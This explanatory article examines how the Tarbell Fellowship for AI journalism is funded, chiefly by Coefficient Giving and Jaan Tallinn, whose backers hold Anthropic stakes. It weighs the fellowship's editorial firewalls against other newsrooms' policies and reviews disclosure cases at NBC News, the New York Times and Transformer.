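# Editorial firewalls in the Tarbell Fellowship and other funder-paid AI journalism

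## How the Tarbell Fellowship works and who pays for it

The Tarbell Fellowship is a one-year programme that trains journalists to cover artificial intelligence and then places them as reporters in established newsrooms. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit in San Francisco, runs the programme and pays the fellows' salaries. Nearly all of the Center's recorded funding comes from philanthropists who think advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. An editor who takes a fellow gets a full-time reporter on a demanding beat without paying the salary, but has to work out whether the Center or its donors gain any influence over the news in return.

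Newsrooms usually deal with this worry through an editorial firewall, a rule that people who give or raise money have no part in deciding what is reported or how. Proof News, a data-journalism outlet, promises "a firewall between news coverage decisions and sources of all revenue", wording it adopted from the Institute for Nonprofit News. That wording suits a newsroom that collects its own donations, but the fellowship's money passes through an intermediary. A funder (a person or foundation) gives money to Tarbell, which selects, trains and pays the reporters. The host newsroom, whose editors assign and edit the fellow's stories, may never deal with the funder. The fellowship therefore needs two firewalls, one between the funder and Tarbell and one between Tarbell and the host. Tarbell promises both, in rules that differ in scope and detail.

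### From application to newsroom

The current recruiting round is for 2027-28. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, applications closed on 22 November 2026 and a work test runs through December and January. Candidates then interview with Tarbell before interviewing with newsrooms in February and March, so editors at host newsrooms choose among people Tarbell has already screened. Tarbell expects to finalize the list of fellows in late March.

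Training starts on 7 June 2027 with a full-time remote course in AI and journalism, which includes guest lectures and graded assignments. It ends in August with a week of in-person workshops and talks. Tarbell describes the training as three months long, though the dates come to eleven weeks. Fellows then work in a newsroom from September to the following May, and some may stay for another year. They need the right to work where the newsroom is, since Tarbell seldom sponsors visas. As of September 2026, the partner newsrooms were in Hong Kong, London and five American cities.

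Salaries for the coming round run from $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and local living costs. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years' experience and a strong record, get $115,000 to $135,000. For the previous round, *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026) reported ranges of $60,000 to $80,000 for ordinary fellows and $90,000 to $110,000 for senior fellows, who then needed only five years' experience. The ordinary range rose by a quarter at the bottom and by half at the top in a year.

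Past hosts include *TIME*, *MIT Technology Review*, CBS News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Tarbell now lists partners including NPR, CNBC, *USA Today*, the *Seattle Times*, *Scientific American* and the newsletter *Newcomer*. The fellowship has an obvious appeal for newsrooms that are cutting staff. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a critical review of the 2025 cohort, noted that NBC News announced major layoffs that October, a month after taking on its Tarbell fellow.

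### Origins and growth

Cillian Crosson, now Tarbell's executive director, founded Training for Good in 2021 and launched the fellowship there the next year. Training for Good came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of the movement's members and donors prioritise reducing risks from AI.

The fellowship was open to subjects other than artificial intelligence until 2024, when Tarbell restricted it to that field. In a fundraising appeal on Manifund, a website where donors back charitable projects, Tarbell reported that it had picked its first five fellows, for 2023, from more than 950 candidates. Three went to *TIME*, one went to the magazine *Coda*, and one freelanced with the *New Yorker*. Tarbell expected one to make a career of covering global development and another to write about nuclear policy, while a third was working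 on intimate partner violence.

Tarbell planned to take five fellows in 2024, on stipends of up to $50,000 pro rata, and Crosson was looking for $405,000 to close the budget. The Washington Examiner counted seven fellows in the 2024 class and 16 in the 2025 class. Tarbell now also publishes *Transformer*, a publication about AI, and pays for residencies and individual reporting projects. In October 2026 it announced a $10 million programme of grants to newsrooms.

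### Where the money comes from

The most complete public tally of grants to Tarbell is Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, which lists 17 since 2022, totaling $25,993,457. It is an entry in Trace, a database of AI safety grants that Manifund compiles from public sources.

| Funder | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 5 | $23,100,930 | 88.9% |
| Jaan Tallinn | 3 | $2,110,000 | 8.1% |
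| EA Infrastructure Fund | 1 | $593,334 | 2.3% |
| Future of Life Institute | 1 | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Seven others | 7 | $39,193 | 0.2% |

Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic organisation that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it gives away has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter. Tallinn is a co-founder of Skype. Coefficient Giving and Tallinn together account for 97% of the total.

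Donors other than Coefficient have given Tarbell $2.9 million since 2022, a total that covers five years. Sixteen fellows on the lowest salary in the coming round would cost $1.2 million a year, so that total would pay for fewer than two and a half such cohorts, with nothing left for staff, teaching or *Transformer*. Tarbell could probably survive the loss of any other donor, but without Coefficient it would have to shrink drastically or find a replacement on the same scale.

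This gives Coefficient no say over any particular story, but it does let Coefficient end most of Tarbell's work by declining to renew its funding, as Tarbell's managers surely know. The pressure falls much more on Tarbell than on host newsrooms such as *TIME* or CBS, which would each lose one reporter and carry on. If dependence on one donor distorts anything, it is more likely to affect Tarbell's decisions about whom to select and what to teach them than the editing at the host newsrooms.

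Not all of Tarbell's supporters think the concentration of funding is a problem. Marcus Abramovitch, who gave $7,500, wrote in a comment collected in Trace that he disliked seeing charities try very hard to raise money from outside Open Philanthropy, and called this a sort of tragedy of the commons. His view is sensible if effective altruist charities all draw on one pool of donors, since each works to win money that another would have used equally well. But it suits an organisation that supplies reporters poorly, because having many unconnected donors is itself a protection against funder influence.

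### Why the totals differ

Other published figures seem to contradict these. Open Philanthropy's grant page for the fellowship shows only $575,000, but that money went to Training for Good early in the programme's life, so a search for grants to the Tarbell Center can miss it. The Washington Examiner, drawing on Tarbell's own reporting, gave a range of $100,000 to $1 million each for the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The institute's $150,000 falls within that range. Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so Trace lists him where others list the fund. His two gifts before September 2026 total $1,303,000, which is above the range. One may have arrived after Tarbell drew up the list, or Tarbell may have assigned each gift its own range. He gave a third, $807,000 for general support, in September 2026.

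Sources differ more on who funds Tarbell than on the amounts. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a directory entry last modified in July 2026, lists eleven funders. Trace also lists eleven, but only four appear in both. Among those missing from Trace are the Casey & Family Foundation, the Newman Family Charitable Fund and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. Neither list includes Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, although *Transformer* has disclosed that Longview gave to Tarbell.

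The true total must therefore be higher than $26 million, and Coefficient's share somewhat lower than 89%. But the missing donors would need to have given $2.9 million to bring that share down to 80%, and more than $20 million to bring it down to half. Nothing about them suggests they gave more than $20 million.

The 89% figure covers the whole Center, not just the fellowship. According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, Coefficient is also the main funder of that publication, so some of the $23 million has gone to journalists who are not fellows in other newsrooms. A restricted grant, which must be spent on a stated purpose, would show how much, but general support does not. The difference between restricted and general funding matters less than usual in Tarbell's case, because the Center exists to get AI covered and any gift to it supports that coverage.

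### What the donors believe

Moskovitz signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and has received money from Moskovitz and Tuna. The EA Infrastructure Fund supports the effective altruism movement. The leading donors are therefore less independent of one another than a reader might assume from a list of eleven.

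Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, filed its $575,000 grant under its work to build up the community of people concerned with global catastrophic risks, not under support for the press. Tarbell's pitch to donors on Manifund listed journalists' scepticism that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years as one of the problems with AI coverage, alongside thin staffing and overstretched editors. Readers who share that scepticism will be troubled that this treats one side of a live argument as a gap in reporters' knowledge. Crosson told the Washington Examiner, in reply to such criticism, that fellows and hosts have complete autonomy and that Tarbell supports journalism "from a wide range of perspectives". Tarbell also says that it judges applicants on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not on ideology.

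Some of the people who give money also appear in the coverage. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell after several fellows had interviewed him for stories. He praised them for accuracy and for asking critical questions, and added that "better" did not mean agreeing with him. The sum is trivial and his praise may well be fair, but he is both a supporter and a source.

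### What the donors own

Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, is one of the main subjects fellows cover, and the two largest sources of Tarbell's money have invested in it. MergerLinks (2021), a record of corporate deals, lists Tallinn as the lead investor in Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz among the other investors.

Moskovitz's holding has since become very large. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reported that he and Tuna had moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle that would reinvest the returns. A *New York Times* article of 19 November 2026, excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), put the expected value of his investment in the billions. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic's valuation rose so much in 2026.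 Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February and at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) for the latter figure. A stake worth $500 million in February would have been worth nearly $2 billion by November, before any dilution. Moskovitz had also been a board observer, someone who attends directors' meetings without a vote.

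Moskovitz and Tuna cannot personally spend the gains on shares they moved into a nonprofit, but a higher Anthropic share price still means more money for the causes they favour. An editor would want to know how many shares, if any, they hold outside the nonprofit. Tallinn's present stake is harder to estimate. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, a news report from June 2026, named him among the early investors who stood to gain from the flotation, which suggests that he had kept at least some of his stake.

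Coefficient also has personal ties to the company. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes several. For example, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. More AI money may soon pass through Coefficient, which Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names as one of the two main vehicles through which observers expect the new AI fortunes to reach charities.

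Tarbell accepts no contributions from companies that develop frontier AI and, for now, no personal donations from their employees. But Coefficient has begun pooling money from several donors in funds for particular subjects, including AI safety. If an Anthropic employee gave to such a fund and Coefficient made a grant from it to Tarbell, the money would be neither a corporate contribution nor a personal donation to Tarbell. Editors who rely on the ban should ask whether it covers such grants.

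### Two kinds of conflict

Donors who fear that AI is moving too fast should welcome hard reporting on Anthropic, but those who also own part of the company lose money if that reporting damages it. Moskovitz owns part of Anthropic and has said publicly that he worries it is advancing faster than society can control. Critics have focused separately on the donors' beliefs and their investments. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, traced warnings about AI to organisations backed by the company's allies. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests.

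An editor can handle a financial interest in a named company with familiar tools such as disclosure and recusal. Disclosure means telling readers about the tie in or beside any story that bears on it, and recusal means keeping the fellow off such stories. Both should also cover Anthropic's rivals, since an investor in Anthropic can gain from bad news about OpenAI.

Disclosure and recusal work badly for a belief about AI risk, because the belief bears on the whole beat and a newsroom cannot recuse from AI a reporter it took on to cover AI. The useful protections come earlier and are less visible to readers. They depend on who sits on the selection panel, which experts teach the summer course, whether the host's editors assign the stories themselves, and whether anyone else on the desk knows the subject well enough to argue with the fellow. If Moskovitz and Tallinn sold all their Anthropic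 shares, stories about the company would need a shorter disclosure, but those questions would still be open.

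## What the independence rules promise and where they apply

*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises Crosson's remarks to Semafor about Tarbell's two firewalls. The second, between Tarbell and the host newsroom, protects the decisions editors make once a fellow has arrived. It doesn't cover who becomes a fellow, what fellows learn first or whether Tarbell pays for another year, all of which Tarbell decides or helps decide.

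### What Tarbell promises

*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) quotes Crosson's most specific version of the second promise: "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles." This rules out telling a fellow what to write or a host how to frame it. It doesn't obviously rule out reading drafts or suggesting sources, so a host that objects to those has to say so.

In its profile on Idealist, a site for nonprofit jobs, Tarbell says the journalists it supports follow "their own investigations, not our preferences", but acknowledges that some of its programmes have priority subjects. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the priorities for the new grants to newsrooms, which include accountability reporting on frontier AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI incidents, and developments in China. Recipients keep all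 editorial decisions, so they choose the stories within the subjects Tarbell has set. A fellow's subject is simply AI, which leaves the host newsroom much more room to choose stories than a grant for an investigative team on AI lobbying would.

The promise about donors is vaguer. Crosson told the Washington Examiner that Tarbell keeps "strict editorial independence from all funders and donors". But Tarbell doesn't edit fellows' stories, so a narrow reading of "editorial" would protect very little. Under that reading, a donor could still recommend a candidate, a lecturer or a host newsroom. Crosson later described a firewall around the Center's work as a whole, which is broad enough to forbid such recommendations, and an editor should ask Tarbell whether it does. Naina Bajekal, the communications director at Coefficient Giving and a former executive editor of *Time*, told Tani that Coefficient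 has no involvement in coverage decisions, which also leaves open whether it can make such recommendations.

Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000. Mountain State Spotlight's *Editorial Independence Policy* sets a lower threshold of $5,000 a year for that West Virginia newsroom, but either threshold would include every donor large enough to matter to Tarbell. The size of the gifts is less clear, because Tarbell reported them in ranges so wide that readers could estimate an amount only to within a factor of ten.

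### Who makes each decision

| Decision | Who makes it | Rule that covers it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of fellow | Tarbell, then host editors | Donor firewall; merit, not ideology | Successful candidates, not rejected ones |
| Training | Tarbell | Donor firewall | Some speakers, not the teaching |
| Match with a host | Tarbell and host editors | Donor firewall | The result, not the reasons |
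| Assignment | Host editors | Both firewalls | Very little |
| Editing | Host editors | Both firewalls | Very little |
| Publication | Host editors | Both firewalls | Stories that ran, not stories dropped |
| Disclosure | Host editors | Tarbell asks hosts to disclose | Every published story |
| Extension | Tarbell, with host and fellow | Donor firewall; "mutual interest" | The result, not the reasons |

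For the 2026 round, Tarbell asked applicants for a CV, short answers and writing samples, then set a timed writing task of two to four hours. A host can turn down anyone Tarbell proposes, but it never meets the applicants Tarbell has rejected.

Tarbell says ideology plays no part in this screening, but that is hard to reconcile with its recruiting for the 2025 class. In a call posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tarbell wrote that its ideal applicants "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". It added that people interested in reducing those risks had neglected journalism as a career. A year later, on the same forum, it described its ideal applicants as "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence". The later wording is better because someone who has thought deeply and concluded that the risks are overblown could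 honestly claim to fit it. Neither call proves how Tarbell scored applicants, and it may have judged them entirely on their writing, but an outsider can't check without seeing the rejected applications.

The second firewall doesn't cover training, because fellows take the course before they join a newsroom. Tarbell writes the curriculum, invites the speakers and grades the work, so it has considerable influence over which AI stories a new reporter considers important, though an editor can at least ask for the syllabus. The 2026 programme also promised mentoring from experienced journalists. If a mentor were still advising a fellow in November, a conversation about a story in progress could become editorial direction, even if no one at Tarbell intended it.

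Some evidence suggests that hosts are in charge once the placement begins. People at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Tani that fellows work under the outlets' own editors. The Verge largely treats them as junior employees. These people wouldn't speak on the record, and they had an obvious interest in defending the arrangement. The Washington Examiner, a critic with no such interest, accepted that fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as everything else their hosts publish, although fact-checking happens after someone has chosen the story.

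Kevin Roose, a technology journalist, similarly told Semafor that Tarbell hadn't interfered with editorial decisions when it worked with *Platformer*, Casey Newton's newsletter. His account is second-hand, and he has ties to Tarbell. It has just given $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, his new show with Newton, and he has been one of the fellowship's speakers.

A host can also end the agreement. Semafor took on a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended it after several weeks, without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani, Semafor's media editor, doesn't explain why.

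Extensions are the weakest point in the rules. On its current page, the Tarbell Center offers the possibility of an additional year, and in its 2025 call it said it was open to funding placements of up to 24 months "if there is mutual interest". Some former fellows have accepted Tarbell-funded 12-month extensions, according to its appeal on Manifund. By the time Tarbell considers an extension, it can read months of the fellow's published stories. It could keep its promise never to direct coverage and still prefer to renew the fellows whose coverage it liked. A fellow in the coming round would have at least $75,000 at stake, which is a good reason to care what Tarbell thinks of their stories. This problem can arise without bad faith, and Tarbell could remove most of it by letting the host decide or by setting the criteria before the placement starts.

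The new grants give host newsrooms a similar incentive. NPR is a partner in both the fellowship and *Machine Gods*, and its Power and Influence team has received $250,000 from Tarbell. Tarbell plans to make most grants between $50,000 and $500,000, and a newsroom hoping for the larger amount has more reason to stay on good terms with Tarbell than one that stands to lose a single reporter.

### How other newsrooms and programmes handle it

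Under the standard of the Institute for Nonprofit News, a membership body for nonprofit newsrooms in North America, a newsroom may consider donations to support coverage of particular topics if it keeps editorial control. Proof News has adopted this standard. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* uses the same text and includes a promise to "cede no right of review or influence of editorial content".

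A salary for an AI reporter is a gift to support coverage of a topic, so the arrangement Crosson describes would probably meet the standard. But the standard works best when a newsroom receives money and hires whomever it likes. Tarbell supplies a reporter it has chosen from a large pool of applicants and trained for a summer. The host keeps control of the editorial content, as the standard requires, but only partly controls who produces it. Many hosts are also commercial companies that don't belong to the Institute, so they would have to adopt the rule voluntarily.

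Some newsrooms go further. Filter, a magazine about drug policy, is unusually frank about the influence of funding tied to a topic. Its *Editorial Independence Policy* describes restricted grants as the only way revenue may affect its editorial decisions, and promises to list those grants publicly and label the articles they fund. AP, the news agency, reviews each foundation's commitment to editorial independence before accepting its money. A host that applied AP's test to a Tarbell fellow would need to review Coefficient and the other donors as well as Tarbell, because Tarbell's commitment to independence doesn't guarantee theirs.

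PBS, the American public broadcaster, asks producers to avoid even the public perception that funders have influenced professional judgements. CJR, a magazine about the press, reports that the New York station WNET returned a gift from the Arnold Foundation less than three months after the series it funded began, saying it wanted to remove any perception of influence. By that standard, a firewall can prevent all influence and still not be enough. Tani credits Tarbell fellows with newsworthy scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but also thinks editors should hesitate to take reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view while trust in the media is so low.

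Tarbell has itself returned money because of how keeping it might look. In September 2026 it gave back the $28,650 it had raised through Manifund after Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud in the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Tarbell could easily spare that sum, unlike its funding from Coefficient.

Report for America is the closest parallel in structure, since it is also an intermediary that places reporters in other organisations' newsrooms. Report for the World's *Funding Guidelines*, which cover both programmes, give hosts full control over content and all publishing decisions and give donors no influence over either. Crosson promised almost the same thing, but in a statement to a reporter, while these guidelines are a standing public document. They are looser than Tarbell's policy on anonymity, because donors can ask to remain unnamed.

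The bigger difference is who pays. When Report for America launched in 2017, it offered to pay half of a reporter's salary, with the newsroom paying a quarter and local donors the rest. Tarbell has advertised its placements as fully funded. If hosts paid a quarter of the salaries in Tarbell's coming round, an ordinary fellow would cost them between $18,750 and $30,000 a year. Some newsrooms would drop out at that price. Those that stayed would have shown that they wanted a reporter covering AI enough to spend their own money, and would have a stronger claim to decide whether to keep the reporter. Report for America also lets newsrooms propose the beat, whereas Tarbell chooses the beat first and then looks for newsrooms.

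### Money from an AI company

The Lenfest Institute for Journalism, a nonprofit in Philadelphia, runs a fellowship that takes money directly from the AI industry. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI alone is funding the latest round, with $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits for its products. Unlike Tarbell fellows, who report on AI, Lenfest fellows help newsrooms use it.

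When ProPublica joined, for example, it planned to hire an engineer for two years to explore how machine learning could help the team that gathers tips and documents from the public. An engineer who sorts tips doesn't decide how ProPublica covers OpenAI. The risk is that a newsroom comes to depend on the products of a company it has to investigate, and credits add to that risk in a way that cash doesn't. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*, Werdmuller (2026), who hired two of the fellows as ProPublica's senior director of technology, reports never feeling any need to abandon the newsroom's very careful approach to AI. That is reassuring about how ProPublica adopted the technology, but it isn't evidence about anyone's coverage of OpenAI.

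A newsroom can keep a Lenfest engineer away from its reporters and tell readers about OpenAI's money in one sentence, but it can't keep a Tarbell fellow away from AI coverage. However, Tarbell bans corporate money from frontier AI developers, so its fellows' salaries don't come directly from a company they may have to investigate. An editor who would turn down one programme on principle should have a reason for accepting the other.

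### What an editor should get in writing

Tarbell told applicants for the 2026 round that placement details vary by outlet, so an editor shouldn't assume another newsroom's terms will apply. Crosson's public statements establish who assigns and edits stories, and partly cover disclosure. They don't cover the other terms below, which belong in the host's own agreement.

- The host's editors alone assign, edit and drop stories. Tarbell already promises this for itself. The agreement should extend it to mentors and guest speakers, who may stay in touch with the fellow.
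- Nobody at Tarbell or among its donors sees a draft, a story list or reporting notes before publication. A promise not to direct coverage isn't a promise not to read it. The sentence Retraction Watch uses about ceding no right of review would do with little change.
- The host and Tarbell agree the disclosure wording before the fellow's first story, and name the editor responsible for adding it. Tarbell asks newsrooms to disclose its support, but a request leaves the host free to forget. Public Integrity's *Gift Acceptance Policy* has a simple minimum, which is to disclose the relationship whenever a story mentions a funder. A host should apply that to Tarbell's donors as well as to Tarbell.
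- The fellow declares investments and close personal ties, and the host decides which stories they rule out. Tarbell's in-house publication, *Transformer*, has rules of this kind for its own staff, but they don't bind fellows elsewhere.
- The agreement states who decides on an extension, by what date and on what grounds. The safest version lets the host choose and commits Tarbell to pay within an agreed budget. The host should also be able to end the placement early without harming its chances of a grant or another fellow.
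- Complaints about a story go to the host's standards editor, including any that reach Tarbell first. The fellow needs a separate route for reporting pressure from Tarbell, preferably to someone at the host who has no part in negotiating with it, because Tarbell pays the fellow's salary.

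## Disclosure when a story touches a funder

A disclosure agreement is first seriously tested when a fellow's reporting involves someone who helped pay for it. At NBC News this happened within weeks of the fellow's arrival, and readers learned of the connection only after the company in the story complained.

### NBC News and OpenAI's subpoenas

In October 2025 NBC News published a story by its Tarbell fellow about OpenAI's use of legal demands against nonprofits that had criticised it. One of those critics, the Future of Life Institute, had given Tarbell $150,000. The Civic Tech Field Guide dates the gift to 2024, the year before the fellow joined NBC. The gift is a tiny part of Tarbell's funding, but it would have paid about two fellows for a year at the salaries Tarbell offered in its next round.

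The story first ran without mentioning the gift. OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, but not about the reporting itself, Tani reported that December. NBC "quietly appended a disclosure", in Tani's words. According to the Washington Examiner, the note said that Tarbell pays the fellow's salary and that the institute is one of Tarbell's funders.

OpenAI declined to comment to Tani. Crosson called it "telling" that the company was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings, and an executive at another outlet that has worked with Tarbell accused OpenAI of "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". Tani disclosed in the same article that Semafor had had its own Tarbell placement and ended it after several weeks.

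Nobody has shown that the NBC story contained a factual error, or that Tarbell or the institute influenced it. Other reporting from the same month supports its central claim. In Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025), Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine a state AI safety bill while legislators were still debating it, and of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext. The Tarbell Center now lists Fortune among its partner newsrooms, so a second account is useful. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, reported that OpenAI had served two subpoenas that August, one on Encode and one on Calvin personally. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, played the subpoenas down as routine fact-finding in the Musk case. The two sides disagreed about OpenAI's motive, but both accepted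 that it had sent the subpoenas.

### What the late note cost NBC

Disclosure helps readers see where to be careful. Someone who knew about the institute's gift could have checked whether the story gave OpenAI a fair chance to answer, and whether it accepted the institute's account without checking it. But a disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, and readers can't tell from it whether the conflict changed anything. Disclosure is most useful for a story like NBC's, because other reporters can confirm that a subpoena exists. It is much less useful for a story about whether a company is being reckless, because that depends mostly on the reporter's judgement, and readers have little to check it against.

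NBC could have published the note with the story. It knew who paid the fellow, and Tarbell names its larger donors publicly, so checking would have taken a few minutes. Most likely, nobody checked, since the fellow was new and NBC may have had no routine for it. But a reader who finds out later can't tell an oversight from an attempt to hide something, and people who read the first version may never have seen the note.

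The delay also helped OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in shifting attention from its subpoenas to the reporter's salary. NBC's omission gave the company a legitimate complaint to use for that purpose. Crosson's reply was right about the findings but didn't answer the complaint about disclosure, which NBC in effect conceded when it added the note.

NBC could have limited the damage by dating the note and explaining why it was there. Under a similar rule, Transformer says when it added an update to one of its own stories and what changed. A dated explanation would have briefly embarrassed NBC, but it would have shown later readers that the newsroom was willing to admit a mistake.

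The note also seems to have left out the larger financial interest. It covered the institute's gift but apparently not the Anthropic shares of Coefficient's main backers, who stood to gain more from a damaging story about OpenAI than the institute did. A fuller disclosure could have read:

> The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays this reporter's salary. Its donors include the Future of Life Institute, which appears in this story. Tarbell's largest donor, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. NBC News editors approved and edited the story.

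The note's last sentence is included because NBC's editors know firsthand that it is true. They could not vouch in the same way for a claim that no donor had ever influenced Tarbell. The note should appear near the first mention of the institute, since many readers won't finish the story. If NBC added it late, the note should also give the date it was added and say that OpenAI had raised the connection.

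### Jasmine Sun and the Omidyar residency

NBC had a fellow on its staff and an arrangement with the organisation paying the fellow's salary, but a newsroom may know much less about the past income of a freelancer or a new hire. Jasmine Sun, who writes a newsletter about AI and Silicon Valley, was never a Tarbell fellow but took money from two programmes before joining the *New York Times*.

The larger payment came from Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation founded by eBay's creator, Pierre Omidyar. In January 2026 it named Sun one of nine reporters in residence and gave her subject as the "communities, values, and subcultures that drive the AI industry" (Omidyar Network, 2026). Its job listing, *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, offered $8,000 a month from mid-January to mid-July plus $2,000 for travel, or $50,000 in all. The stipend works out to $96,000 a year, about the middle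 of the range Tarbell now offers its fellows.

The complaint about Sun came from ZeroHedge, a partisan financial website. It reported that the *Times* hired her for its Opinion section in November 2026 and then published her essay about the beliefs of Anthropic's employees, without mentioning the residency. ZeroHedge objected because Omidyar Network owns shares in Anthropic. The essay appeared on the day Anthropic set its IPO price.

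Both funders replied, according to *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), a summary of the ZeroHedge article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Omidyar Network said its residents have full editorial autonomy. Crosson said Tarbell hadn't paid for the essay. It had paid for an earlier story by Sun about data centres, which disclosed the grant. ZeroHedge published no response from the *Times*, and nobody has produced direct evidence that a funder influenced the essay. Omidyar's documents confirm the residency, its subject and the stipend. The missing disclosure, the shareholding and Crosson's reply come from ZeroHedge's account, so they deserve more caution.

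Omidyar Network has closer contact with its residents than Tarbell's donors are supposed to have with fellows, because there is no intermediary. Applicants had to describe in as much detail as possible the stories they hoped to cover, and Omidyar gave priority to beats that overlapped with its own interests, such as market concentration and the governance of technology. It expected residents to publish about one piece a month and check in with its team about twice a month. Omidyar gave up editorial discretion over their work, which is a real protection. But it had seen their story plans before choosing them, and residents who check in that often soon learn what its staff care about.

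Sun's tie to Tarbell was much looser. *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications* (Roush, 2026) described Tarbell's reporting grants as worth $1,000 to $20,000 and open to freelancers and staff reporters anywhere. A fellow's host newsroom knows about Tarbell from the start, but a later employer may learn of an old grant only if the reporter mentions it. Newsrooms should ask new hires and freelancers for a list of recent funders. Transformer asks its freelancers to declare possible conflicts to their editor, who decides whether readers need to know.

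Omidyar's residency had ended four months before the essay appeared, but in deciding whether to disclose a past payment, what the money paid for matters more than the date. The essay's title, as 凤凰网 translated it, refers to a year of conversations with Anthropic employees. If that description is accurate, Omidyar was paying Sun for about half of that year to study the culture of the same industry. Newsrooms should tell readers about money that supported the reporting, however late the essay appears.

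Disclosure of payments for unrelated work needs a cut-off, or an experienced freelancer would have to list old grants in every story. Any cut-off is arbitrary, but a year from the last payment is a reasonable minimum, because for most of that time the reporter may still hope for more money from the same funder. The Tarbell grant falls within the year, but it paid for a different story and connects to Anthropic only through Tarbell's donors. The *Times* could have disclosed it in a list of recent grants on Sun's author page. If Omidyar does own Anthropic shares, the *Times* should have disclosed the residency in the essay itself.

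### Can a publisher of opinions place reporters neutrally?

Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, tells readers that society might be close to developing AI that radically reshapes it, and that this could bring "significant societal-scale risks". It doesn't claim to know how likely either is. It covers AI "through that lens" to help decision-makers anticipate and steer the effects. It also encourages staff to share their own views.

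*Transformer* also has an independence policy, under which Coefficient, its main funder, has no part in choosing or reviewing stories. *Transformer* promises to disclose the relationship when it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one, and states that its work doesn't represent the views of Tarbell or the fellows. The policy page lists its last update as 8 September 2025 but uses the name Coefficient Giving, which dates from that November, so somebody evidently changed the text without updating the date. The error is minor, but a publication should mark edits to its ethics page.

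On 9 November 2026 *Transformer*'s editor called on Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to resign. In *Jensen Huang should resign*, Hashim (2026) wrote that Huang had admitted to an affair, widely thought to be with a former executive of a large Nvidia customer, after publicly describing his dealings with her as normal. Hashim considered the affair a conflict of interest and wrote that Huang appeared to have misled investors. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) reported that he resigned three days later. 凤凰网 reported that Nvidia's board reappointed him on 23 November.

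ZeroHedge connected the column to Coefficient's money, but no one has shown that a donor influenced it. Hashim's main argument was about corporate governance, and a reader with no opinion on AI risk could accept it. Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian (2026) took a similar view in *Why Jensen Huang Should Not Be Reinstated as Nvidia's CEO*, published in *TIME*, though *TIME* has hosted Tarbell fellows.

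Hashim's column has no note about funding, and *Transformer*'s policy didn't require one because Nvidia isn't a funder. A note about the donors' Anthropic shares wouldn't have told readers much, because Anthropic is one of Nvidia's customers and it is hard to say whether Anthropic's investors would gain or lose from Huang's departure. Reuters treated the resignation as a blow to the whole AI boom, which would have been bad for people with billions of dollars invested in it.

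The column creates a bigger problem for fellows in other newsrooms. Suppose a fellow at CNBC, one of Tarbell's partners, had asked Nvidia for comment the following week. Nvidia's press office could fairly have pointed out that the organisation paying the reporter also publishes *Transformer*, whose editor wanted Huang gone. CNBC's editors would have had to deal with that objection even if the fellow had never read the column.

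Newspapers have a similar problem, since one company usually owns both the newsroom and the opinion pages. But their readers see both under the same name and can take that into account. A CNBC viewer has no reason to know that *Transformer* exists, let alone that it shares a parent organisation with the fellowship.

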